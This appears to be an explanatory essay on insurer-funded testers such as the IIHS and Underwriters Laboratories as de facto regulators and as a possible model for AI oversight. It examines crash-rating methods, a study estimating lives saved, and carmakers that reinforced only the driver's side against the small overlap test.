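# Insurer-funded testing bodies as de facto regulators of AI safety

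## How insurers came to test other people's products

An insurer-funded testing body is an organisation that insurers pay to test other companies' products and publish the results. The best-known example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Carmakers design cars with its tests in mind. That makes the IIHS a de facto regulator, meaning a body with no legal power whose standards firms follow because their sales, insurance or reputation depend on doing so.

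AI has renewed interest in this arrangement. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that the IIHS is a better model for overseeing AI developers than auditors whom the developers choose and pay. Both arguments rely on the history of fire and car insurance.

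### Why an insurer pays for safety

Insurance shifts some of the incentive to prevent losses from the policyholder to the insurer. A driver with full theft cover has less reason to lock the car, a problem economists call moral hazard, but the insurer saves money on every theft or crash that does not happen. An article published by the Cato Institute, condensed from a 2012 law review paper, argues that competition adds to this incentive, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win customers. Car insurers, for instance, often took 20% off the premium for drivers who fitted Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. Scholars dispute how far insurance reduces harm in practice.

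Insurers cannot use discounts or policy conditions to influence car design directly, because their customer is the driver. The carmaker decides how strong to make a door pillar, and it has no contract with the driver's insurer. Insurers can, however, tell buyers which cars protect people, and hope that buyers' choices push carmakers to build safer ones.

Testing products costs money, and much of the benefit goes to rival insurers. Suppose a crash-test programme costs $10 million a year and cuts the whole industry's claims by $100 million. An insurer with 5% of the market that paid for the programme alone would spend $10 million to save $5 million. If companies with 94% of the market split the cost by market share, the same insurer would pay about $530,000 to save $5 million.

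According to *Membership*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), its more than 100 member insurers write 94% of US private car liability premiums. Each pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its premiums, so every new member lowers the bill for the others. An insurer that stayed out would still benefit from safer cars without paying, so the IIHS gives members some things that outsiders do not get, including industry-wide loss data and software that identifies a vehicle from its serial number. First-time members pay a fifth of the full rate in their first year.

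### Fire insurers and their laboratory

Fire insurers had turned to product testing a century before the first crash rating. In 1892 the companies due to insure the next year's Chicago world's fair considered refusing, because miles of untried electrical wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster. Local underwriters' associations sent for William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. Merrill had already urged his employer to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but had been turned down. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, credits his inspections at least in part for the insurers' decision to cover the fair.

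Merrill then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional underwriters' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. He ran his first test there on 24 March 1894. The laboratory took the name Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in 1901. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, contributed roughly $300,000 in the early years, according to the Tax Court's findings in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*.

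Manufacturers responded to Merrill's tests almost at once. After he and a colleague wrote reports criticising some of the standard fire sprinklers of the day, the makers came to pay their respects and began to improve the sprinklers as the reports suggested. Merrill and his colleague had expected experts in the East to attack the reports.

The first product Merrill tested was asbestos paper, which he found fireproof but unfit as an electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work, with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and that the material later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. Fire tests measured only how materials burned, and fire insurers did not pay claims for lung disease. Any tester whose funders care about only one kind of loss may likewise miss other harms.

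By 1912, manufacturers were already paying UL for tests. The National Board's president told members that year that the Board had financed UL's buildings and charged no rent, in a speech reprinted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*. In 1917, UL separated its finances from the Board's entirely. Merrill wanted distance from what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda, while the Board feared being drawn into lawsuits over UL's disputes with manufacturers.

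Weil is only partly right that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to fire insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Insurers founded and housed the laboratory, but manufacturers' fees supported the tests well before UL split from the insurers. Use of UL's safety label also grew fastest around and after the split, from 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. UL's history therefore cannot establish that insurers' money kept the tests honest.

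Other insurance men wrote rules for installing the equipment. By the account of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), insurance executives set it up in 1896 to settle on one standard for sprinklers, when nine were in use within 100 miles of Boston. Only insurance underwriting firms could join until 1904, according to PEI, a petroleum equipment trade association. The NFPA now works on more than 300 codes and standards, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones* (2024). They include the National Electrical Code, which dates from 1897 and which all 50 states have adopted.

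Such a code has no legal force until a government adopts it. Governments nearly always do, according to CSIS, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly. Even so, research by the NFPA's policy institute found that nearly a third of states had skipped at least one update of the electrical code in ten years, and that many had amended it to remove safety rules.

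### The IIHS and the people who pay for it

Three insurance associations founded the IIHS in 1959, at first only to fund road safety work by universities and other groups. It became a research organisation in 1969 under William Haddon, a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, road safety had until then meant preventing crashes, and Haddon widened it to cover every way of reducing the losses from them, including car design.

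The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister body of the IIHS that dates from 1972, collects claims data from companies with over 85% of the US private car insurance market and publishes losses by make and model. One of its first findings was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people believed that their agility helped them avoid crashes. The IIHS often uses HLDI's data on how cars fare on the road to decide what to test.

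Insurers control both bodies. IIHS's *Member groups* describes them as "wholly supported" by car insurers and two insurance associations. Of the 35 people on the board that IIHS (2026) lists, 32 work for insurance companies, two run the insurers' trade associations, and one is the president of the IIHS. No carmaker, consumer group or public agency has a seat. CSIS raises a general worry about standards set by private bodies that voters cannot remove and that need not consider anything beyond their own losses, and the makeup of this board gives that worry some support. Insurers and motorists want the same thing in most crashes, but their interests may sometimes differ.

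The IIHS's testing is also less separate from politics than its tax status suggests. The institute tells prospective members that it does not lobby, but its own timeline lists it among the safety advocates who "lobbied for decades" for compulsory airbags.

Insurers, manufacturers, government and donors are the four possible funders of a testing body. UL is the standard example of a tester funded by manufacturers. A federal appeals court noted in 1943, in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, that UL's income came almost entirely from manufacturers' fees, which they owed whether or not the product passed. UL therefore had no need to pass a product to collect its fee, though a tester may still want the customer to come back. In government, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, runs its own crash-rating programme. METR, a nonprofit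 in California that evaluates AI models, relies mainly on donations.

### How a car gets its rating

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began issuing crash ratings in 1995. It bases a rating on its own crash test, the manufacturer's test, or the rating of another car with the same structure. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), a study by three IIHS researchers, describes these sources and credits the ratings with saving about 48,000 lives.

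For its own crashes the IIHS buys the car from a dealer like any other customer, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. Engineers then follow a test protocol, the written procedure that fixes what they test, how they test it and how they score the result. In the original front test the car runs at 40 miles per hour into a barrier with a crushable aluminium face. The barrier catches 40% of the car's width on the driver's side, and this share is the overlap. The scoring has three parts:

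- **Structure.** Engineers measure intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.
- **Injury.** Sensors in the crash dummy record the stress on its head, neck, chest, legs and feet.
- **Movement.** Technicians put greasepaint on the dummy beforehand, so that smears show what it hit, and engineers study the film.

The first and third parts guard against overinterpreting the results from one dummy. A near miss for a dummy the size of an average man could be a serious injury for a taller or shorter driver.

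More than a hundred models are on sale and the IIHS has a limited budget, so it also accepts crash tests that carmakers run themselves. Under the terms in IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), the manufacturer follows the IIHS protocol and hands over video, photographs, intrusion measurements and the full sensor record, and IIHS engineers assign the rating. How much the IIHS accepts depends on the company's record. A company with no history at the IIHS may submit only one kind of crash test, and only after its car has earned a good rating in a related test that the IIHS ran. The IIHS accepts no manufacturer data for headlights or for the updated version of the original front test.

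The third source is last year's rating, which carries over without a new crash test if the model has not changed in any way that would affect the result. The IIHS may also extend a rating to a near-identical model sold under another badge or to a plug-in hybrid version, but never to a fully electric one. It asks carmakers what they have changed and checks their answers against trade journals, auto shows and other public sources.

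So a tester that insurers fund still depends on carmakers for part of its evidence. The IIHS occasionally repeats their crash tests at its own laboratory to deter misreporting, and it uses the time saved by accepting their results to develop new tests. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the work, because the IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating.

Two government programmes run alongside these ratings. Every new car must by law meet federal safety standards, which have been in force since 1968. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which began in 1978, gives buyers comparative information but, like the IIHS ratings, doesn't require carmakers to reach any particular score. It now uses a five-star scale that covers frontal crashes, side crashes and rollover, as Motor1's *New car crash test ratings* describes.

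The crashes differ too. NHTSA drives the full width of a car's front into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour, which puts the most strain on seat belts and airbags. A partial overlap puts more strain on the car's structure, because less of the front end absorbs the energy, and the IIHS chose it for its first test to fill that gap in the government's testing. It filled another in 2003 with a side test. The front of the government's moving barrier, designed in the early 1980s, sat below the dummies' heads, so the IIHS built one as tall as the front of a sport utility vehicle.

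### From a rating to a design

About half of the first vehicles in the 1995 programme earned marginal or poor ratings. Since the 2013 model year, practically all have earned good ratings in that test. Side-crash ratings also improved, with about one vehicle in five earning a good rating in 2003 and nearly all current designs doing so. For example, the 2005 Mitsubishi Lancer, which had no side airbags, was rated poor, and the 2008 model, which had them, was rated good.

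The IIHS's explanation is that carmakers design for its tests because they know buyers consult the ratings. IIHS (2025) adds that progress sped up after 2005, when it began giving the best performers its Top Safety Pick award, which carmakers can use in advertisements. The account is plausible, but it is the IIHS's own and includes no sales figures. Its weakest part is the claim that ratings affect sales. The IIHS has no other way to influence carmakers, because it doesn't write insurance policies and so can't refuse to cover a car or raise its premium.

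Federal law sometimes follows insurers' ratings. In 1995 the IIHS rated 82% of head restraints poor for height and position, and a federal standard in force since 2010 now requires dimensions that would earn a good rating on nearly every new car. Roof strength is a weaker example, because the government published its updated standard in 2009, the year the IIHS test began, so the ratings can hardly have prompted it. The IIHS stopped testing roof strength in 2022, partly on the grounds that the federal standard had come close to its own requirement for a good rating, but Schumacher and colleagues place the federal minimum in the low range of the IIHS's marginal band, well short of a good rating.

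Carmakers have also agreed to add safety equipment without a law requiring it. The IIHS and NHTSA announced that ten of them had committed to making automatic emergency braking standard, and the carmakers that signed on eventually accounted for more than 99% of the US market.

A crash test no longer helps anyone choose between cars once nearly all of them earn a good rating, and the IIHS retired its original front test in 2024. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less accurate once it becomes a target. A carmaker can earn the same good rating by making its car safer in every crash or only in the crash that the IIHS stages.

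## Did the crash ratings save lives?

The IIHS ratings have very probably saved many thousands of lives. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that they saved 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. They had to assume that without the tests, the share of good-rated cars on the road would have stayed at its starting level. They value the lives at $538 billion, compared with the $600 million that member insurers paid to the IIHS and HLDI over the years.

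### How the study counts

The study covers five tests. The oldest, introduced in 1995, is the front test now called the moderate overlap test. In the side test, which began in 2003, a 3,300-pound barrier hits the driver's side at 31 miles per hour. The roof test, which began in 2009, pressed a metal plate against the roof. To earn a good rating, the roof had to withstand four times the car's weight before crushing five inches. The small overlap test runs the car into a rigid barrier that catches only 25% of its width, as when a front corner hits a tree or a pole. The IIHS introduced it for the driver's side in 2012 and for the passenger's side in 2017, and these count as two of the five tests.

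The researchers matched each test with one kind of death in the federal census of fatal crashes. They counted deaths of people in the front seats in frontal crashes for the front tests, deaths of people in the outer seats in side crashes for the side test, and deaths in rollovers for the roof test. They then compared deaths per registered car between good-rated cars and all other rated cars. The effectiveness of a good rating, E, is the proportional difference between the two rates. If good-rated cars have 47% fewer such deaths per registered car, E is 0.47.

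The formula also needs G, the share of rated cars on the road that have a good rating. For each year:

lives saved = deaths × E × (G now − G at start) ÷ (1 − E × G now)

In an invented example, 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year, E is 0.47, and G has risen from 0.2 to 0.9. If the risk in a car without a good rating is set at 1, the risk in a good-rated car is 0.53. The average risk across today's cars is then 1 − 0.47 × 0.9, or 0.577. With the old mix of cars, it would have been 1 − 0.47 × 0.2, or 0.906. Deaths would have been higher in the same proportion, at about 1,570, so by this formula the test saved about 570 lives.

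Because G counts cars on the road, it changes more slowly than the ratings of new models. HLDI's *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019) reports that the good-rated share of rated cars rose from under 1% in 2003 to 79% in 2018 for the side test, and from 8% in 2012 to 45% in 2018 for the driver-side small overlap test. With those shares as G and the study's figures for belted occupants, the formula would give an estimate of roughly 590 lives saved by the side test for every 1,000 deaths in 2018, and about 80 by the small overlap test.

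The study's results by test and seat-belt use are as follows:

| Test | Began | Lives saved, belted | Lives saved, unbelted | E, belted | E, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | 7,831 | 17,089 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Side | 2003 | 11,311 | 6,913 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 265 | 1,167 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Small overlap, driver side | 2012 | 2,015 | 1,577 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
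| Small overlap, passenger side | 2017 | 39 | 146 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The moderate overlap test accounts for just over half of the total. About 56% of the people saved were not wearing seat belts. The passenger-side test accounts for only 185 of the lives saved, partly because it is the newest and partly because the passenger seat is often empty.

Schumacher and colleagues calculated the total five ways, varying which cars they included and whether they treated belted and unbelted people separately. The results ranged from 48,352 to 55,149, and the researchers used the lowest as their headline figure. All five versions hold G at its starting level, so the narrow range doesn't test that assumption. The study also gives no margin of statistical error for the total.

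The dollar figure comes from multiplying the number of lives saved each year by the government's value of a statistical life for that year, which is the amount society would pay for safety improvements that prevent one death. That value rose from $2.7 million in 1999 to $13.7 million in 2024. Lowering or raising each year's value by 40%, as government guidance suggests, gives a total of $323 billion to $753 billion.

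IIHS (2026) publicises a "nearly 900-fold return on investment", which is $538 billion divided by $600 million. That ratio leaves out most of the cost, because carmakers and their customers paid for the stronger structures and the airbags. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a federal study that counted such costs, found a much lower ratio for federal safety standards. From 1968 to 2019, buyers paid just over $1 trillion for equipment linked to the standards and for the fuel to carry its weight, and the benefit was $17.3 trillion, or about 16 to 1.

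The ratio also does not measure what the insurers got for their money, because the value of a statistical life excludes medical, legal and insurance costs, which are the costs insurers bear.

### Whether good ratings predict fewer deaths

Before 2026, IIHS researchers compared ratings with road deaths in several studies that adjusted for differences between drivers and between cars. They usually compared good-rated cars with poor-rated ones. Schumacher and colleagues compare good-rated cars with all others, so their percentages should normally be smaller.

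The side test has the best support. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), looked only at cars with standard side airbags for the head and torso. They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported driver-side crashes, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Compared with drivers of poor-rated cars, drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die, drivers of acceptable cars 64%, and drivers of marginal cars 49%. When these risks are weighted by the number of crashes in each group, the risk in good-rated cars is about 46% lower than in the other cars combined, close to the 47% that the 2026 study found for belted occupants.

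According to Mueller, death risk also falls steadily as a car's measurements in the side test improve, not only when its rating improves. That pattern is harder to attribute to chance or to where the IIHS set its rating cutoffs.

The evidence for the moderate overlap test is more mixed. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) studied fatal crashes between two vehicles. Comparing drivers in the same collision removes many differences in where, when and how fast people drive. In head-on crashes, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had about 74% lower odds of death than the driver of the poor-rated one, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. A later analysis of 14 years of crashes, which IIHS now cites, estimated the reduction at 46%.

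Farmer's estimate for all crashes between similar vehicles was only 34% and was not statistically significant. Schumacher and colleagues accept that this is the fairer comparison for their work, because they too counted more than head-on collisions. So the test that accounts for over half of the 48,352 lives is supported by the less certain of Farmer's two results.

The small overlap test shows a much smaller benefit. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable vehicles and a statistically insignificant 5% for marginal ones.

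The true benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger than the 12% reduction overall, because federal records don't identify these crashes and the study had to include every frontal crash. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) cites earlier research in which small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If the whole benefit came from that quarter, the reduction in small overlap crashes would be nearly half.

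Even so, the 2026 study seems to overstate this test's effect. Its estimates of 20% for belted people and 25% for unbelted people are well above 12%, even though its comparison group includes acceptable cars, which did almost as well as good ones. Schumacher and colleagues call their numbers "slightly higher". Using 12% instead would roughly halve the estimate of 3,592 lives saved by the driver-side test, but would reduce the overall total by only about 4%.

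Another problem is that the institute was evaluating its own programme. Joseph Nolan, one of the study's three authors, is the chief operating officer of the IIHS, and the ratings and vehicle data come from internal IIHS and HLDI databases. The study does not answer this concern directly. It notes that most of its estimates are close to published ones, but IIHS researchers produced those too.

Outside research gives partial support. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?* (2007), university economists Harless and Hoffer compared successive versions of the same model that had earned different ratings. They reasoned that similar people buy each version, so a change in the death rate is more likely to come from the car. In passenger cars, better frontal ratings from both NHTSA and the IIHS were associated with lower death rates.

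The worst-rated trucks had lower driver death rates on average than the best-rated, according to *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), a university press release on research by Harless and Hoffer. They urged caution about the IIHS results, particularly for trucks, because few models had gone through the IIHS test more than once. Their finding is still relevant to the 2026 total, which is not adjusted for vehicle type.

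Another study, *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, found no link between side ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat. But it included only 172 passengers in rated cars; 58% of those in good-rated cars died, compared with 55% of those in poor-rated ones. It also covered only crashes in which somebody died, so it left out any that everyone survived, which makes a real benefit hard to detect.

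### Drivers, airbags and federal rules

Careful drivers may prefer safer cars, and they would die less often in any car. NHTSA (1994) therefore adjusted for the car's weight and the driver's age and sex when it checked its own frontal ratings against deaths in head-on collisions. Schumacher and colleagues made none of these adjustments. They reply that their results resemble those of earlier studies that did. This is a fair answer for side crashes, since Teoh and Lund's full set of adjustments only changed the estimated reduction in deaths from 76% to 70%.

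Schumacher and colleagues found that people in cars without good ratings wore seat belts less often. Calculating belted and unbelted deaths separately lowered their total from 52,937 to 48,352.

That correction is probably incomplete, because registration records don't show who wears a seat belt, so the study can only divide unbelted deaths by all registered cars. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of people in good-rated cars and 15% of people in other cars travel unbelted, and that the cars are equally safe. Unbelted deaths per registered car would still be a third lower in the good-rated cars, and the formula would include that difference in the estimated benefit of a good rating. The same difference in belt use would make the benefit to belted people look slightly smaller than it is. This may help explain why a good moderate overlap rating appears to cut deaths by 44% among unbelted people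 but only 19% among belted people.

Teoh and Lund's results give another reason for caution about death rates per registered car. In crashes on the occupant's own side, cars rated good in the side test had a death rate 68% lower than cars rated poor. But their death rate was also 57% lower in frontal crashes and 65% lower in rear crashes, which the side test does not imitate. Teoh and Lund argue that a stronger passenger compartment helps in many kinds of crash, and that death rates followed the four ratings less consistently in the other types. Both points are reasonable, but safer drivers or newer designs could also lower death rates in every type of crash.

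Newer cars were gaining other safety features during the same years. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, prevents some fatal crashes. Teoh and Lund cautioned that if better-rated cars had it more often, an analysis based on registrations "mistakenly would attribute any effect to the rating". The 2026 study, which Teoh co-wrote, relies on registrations.

The 2026 study deals with this by leaving some cars out. Its main analysis includes only cars with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 model year onwards, only those that also have side airbags and stability control, because the final federal rules on both appeared in 2007. Before the study treated belted and unbelted people separately, it estimated 54,887 lives saved with no such limits and 50,349 with the strictest ones. Schumacher and colleagues find the small difference reassuring, but add that leaving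 out cars without side airbags may undercount the lives saved, since the side test encouraged carmakers to fit side airbags.

However, the main version still includes older cars without side airbags. The 2005 Toyota RAV4 earned a poor side rating as standard and a good one with optional side airbags, which only 34% of buyers chose, according to HLDI. Airbags therefore saved some of the lives credited to the side test. Carmakers had reasons besides the test to fit them, including their commitment to protect people in cars struck by taller vehicles and, later, the federal rules.

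The authors rely mainly on timing to account for the government's tests and standards. NHTSA's frontal ratings began in 1978, so most of their influence on design should have come before 1995. Its side ratings began with 1997 models, six years before the IIHS side test. By the time NHTSA added a side crash into a pole for 2012 models, about 90% of the cars the IIHS had rated already had a "good" rating in the IIHS side test.

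The content of the tests is better evidence than their dates. NHTSA bases its ratings on readings from the dummies, while the IIHS also scores how well the car's structure resists intrusion. When Teoh and Lund put all the parts of the IIHS side rating into one model, only a better structure score significantly predicted a lower driver death rate.

### Whether cars would have improved anyway

The number of lives credited to a test depends on what would have happened without it. In the invented example, G rose from 0.2 to 0.9, and the formula gave about 570 lives saved. If G would have reached 0.55 without the test, the test saved only about 285 of those lives.

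Carmakers improve safety without being forced to. Simons and colleagues separated the equipment that federal rules brought about from what carmakers were already installing before NHTSA proposed a rule. The voluntary part accounted for 37% of the benefits. Ratings may have prompted some of it, so the figure does not show what carmakers would have done with neither rules nor ratings. The federal researchers also had to assume, much as the IIHS did, that voluntary installation would have stayed at its earlier level, so they credited all later growth to the rules.

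The long-run trend in vehicle design supports both sides. *The effects of vehicle redesign on the risk of driver death* (Farmer and Lund, 2015) used models that had not changed from one year to the next to separate the effect of design from the effects of roads, behaviour and ageing cars. Cars generally became safer than 1984 models only from the 1996 model year, just after the IIHS ratings began, although frontal airbags were also spreading in the 1990s. For pickups and SUVs, driver death risk peaked with the 1988 models, seven years before the first IIHS rating.

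Farmer and Lund estimated that changes in vehicles prevented 7,700 driver deaths in 2012, but they did not separate the effects of regulation, testing and buyer demand. The IIHS's figure of 48,352 lives saved averages about 1,860 a year, with more in the later years, so it does not look impossibly large next to the estimate for all vehicle changes.

Dividing the credit is hard even for devices whose effects researchers know well. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, starts with 1,000 driver deaths in frontal crashes of cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut the deaths to 879, adding seat belts cuts them to 510, and adding airbags cuts them to 381. In that order, airbags get credit for saving 129 lives. If airbags came first and were just as effective, they would get credit for 253, although the three devices together would still save 619. A stronger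 passenger compartment likewise saves lives partly by allowing belts and airbags to work, so adding the IIHS's total to the government's counts for belts and airbags would count some people twice.

Schumacher and colleagues say that the timing of the tests lets them credit the improvements to the IIHS "with some certainty". They also say their count may miss some lives saved, because carmakers may have strengthened models that the IIHS never rated, and because the count for the moderate overlap test starts in 1999 and so omits any gains from the first four years. These omissions could offset some of the overcounting, but the study does not estimate how much.

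The best evidence that the tests changed car design is that cars did badly each time the IIHS introduced a new one. In the first small overlap tests, in 2012, only about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, even though nearly all new cars already earned good ratings in the moderate overlap test, which differed mainly in striking a wider part of the front. By 2023, virtually every car the IIHS tested earned a good rating in the small overlap test. If carmakers had been improving frontal protection at the same pace regardless of the tests, far more cars should have done well the first time, and protection on the passenger's side should have improved as reliably as on the driver's side, but it did not.

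## The small overlap test and the untested passenger side

From 2012 until 2017, the IIHS ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side. Many carmakers strengthened that side, but some left the passenger's side much as it was. Crashes on the two sides are almost mirror images, so the gap between a car's two results measures fairly directly how far its maker had prepared for the test.

### Why the corner of a car is weak

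A car's crumple zone sits mostly in the middle half of its front. Two steel rails run back from the bumper, and in a full-width or moderate overlap crash at least one of them folds and absorbs energy that would otherwise reach the people inside. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) defines a small overlap crash as one whose force lands outside those rails. The force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between the engine and the cabin). The wheel can move back into the footwell and injure the driver's legs and feet, as Automotive Fleet reported when the test began.

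The damage also makes the airbag less useful. The steering column tends to shift to the right with the airbag, so the dummy's head slides off the left side of the bag, according to IIHS's *Safety gains ground* (2014). The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, compared with 35 in the government's full-width test, so the same car must absorb about 30% more energy with much less structure.

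The IIHS released its first results in August 2012, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. It chose this class because expensive cars usually get new safety features first. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 earned good ratings and the Infiniti G an acceptable one. Four cars were rated marginal, including the BMW 3 Series, and four were rated poor: the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models. Adrian Lund, then president of the IIHS, said that most carmakers designed their cars to do well in the existing front tests and that nobody had dealt with small overlap crashes.

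Carmakers soon had some evidence that the new ratings affected sales. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports on interviews that the IIHS commissioned with 206 of the 314 US Volvo dealers. Among the 158 that gave figures, S60 sales rose 41%, from 267 in the week before the announcement to 376 in the week after. But the week before the announcement was slow. Compared with the week before that, S60 sales rose only about 16%, although sales of all Volvos fell by about 10% over the same period. The survey covers only a few weeks and one car that did well in the test, but the IIHS's account of its influence otherwise lacks this kind of sales evidence.

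### How carmakers repaired the driver's side

Engineers found three main ways to improve the structure. The most common was to reinforce the passenger compartment, especially the door frame. Another was to extend the bumper or add parts near the corner that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, so that it glances off instead of stopping abruptly. Some carmakers also connected the side frame under the fender to the main rail, which gave the crash force another path into the car's structure.

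These changes worked, but they affected how people moved inside the car. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after their makers changed them. Intrusion fell by 6 to 45 centimetres. Cars with heavily reinforced compartments slowed more abruptly, while cars that glanced off the barrier slowed less but threw the dummy further towards the door. Many therefore needed new seat belts or side curtain airbags that reached further forward. In three cases the carmaker had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough, and the risk of injury was higher than in the original test.

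When the Honda CR-V was tested in 2012, the crash pushed more than a foot of structure into the driver's space, and the car earned a marginal rating. For 2015, Honda strengthened the door frame, side frame and front end and changed the restraints. Maximum intrusion fell to five inches, and the rating rose to good.

Such repairs add some weight. In Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, Porsche engineers said they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne specifically for the small overlap test, although Mueller and colleagues describe the increases they saw as modest.

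By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned good ratings, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). That is a large effect in four years for a body that cannot order carmakers to do anything.

### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

IIHS engineers had noticed that some cars had extra bracing at the left front corner but none at the right. A spokesman told Mays that they saw this often enough to start testing the other side (*Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*). Mays asked every major carmaker whether it had strengthened only one side. Honda said its cars protected both occupants equally. Toyota called the information proprietary, and GM, Ford and Nissan did not reply.

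Becky Mueller, an IIHS engineer, led the study that followed. She and her colleagues ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. The passenger-side ratings were provisional because the IIHS had no programme for that side yet.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Did the two sides look alike? | Passenger-side structure compared with driver's side |
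|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
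| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No | 13 inches more intrusion |

In the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely. The RAV4's door came open, which in a real crash could let the passenger fall out. The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016) reports that the RAV4 earned a poor rating on the driver's side when the IIHS first tested it in 2013. Toyota improved the driver's side for 2015 but did not make the same changes on the passenger's side, which also earned a poor rating.

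Six of the seven did worse on the passenger's side, but only four cars had a clear structural gap. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slipped between the two front airbags. The differences in the CR-V and the Tucson were small enough to be normal variation between tests. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, name greater intrusion as the main reason for the difference in ratings across the group.

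Two of those four, the Forester and the CX-5, looked the same on both sides with their bumper covers off. The IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different grade of material, or a few extra millimetres of it, on the driver's side only. It inferred this from the crash results and earlier redesigns, and neither company confirmed it at the time. If the inference is right, an inspector who examined the cars without crashing them would have missed half the one-sided designs.

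No car is perfectly symmetrical. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals in place may also brace the floor in front of the driver, and the passenger's side lacks them. In the Tucson and the CR-V, the worst passenger-side intrusion was in that area. But the intrusion was small in both cars, so this difference in bracing can hardly account for 13 inches of intrusion in the RAV4.

As a control, Mueller's team also put the CR-V and the RAV4 through the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side. Both performed about as well as on the driver's side, well enough for a good rating. The RAV4's passenger side was therefore weak in the small overlap crash, which no organisation tested on that side, rather than weak in general.

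Mueller's explanation was that carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the driver's side, which is the right side of the car there. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both corners against it. Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, suggested that the good moderate overlap results might be another case of carmakers designing cars to do well in the tests.

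That explanation is plausible, but two cars are too few to establish it. The moderate overlap crash loads the main rails, which a carmaker might build alike on both sides because of cost or handling. Carmakers also had two decades to design whole cars around that test, but only four years for the small overlap test.

The seven SUVs were not a random sample either. According to Mays, the Encore, the CR-V, the CX-5 and the RAV4 had all improved their driver-side ratings through changes to an existing design. Carmakers are more likely to strengthen only one side when modifying an existing design than when creating a new one, so one-sided designs were probably less common among all good-rated cars than among these seven.

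### The passenger-side rating

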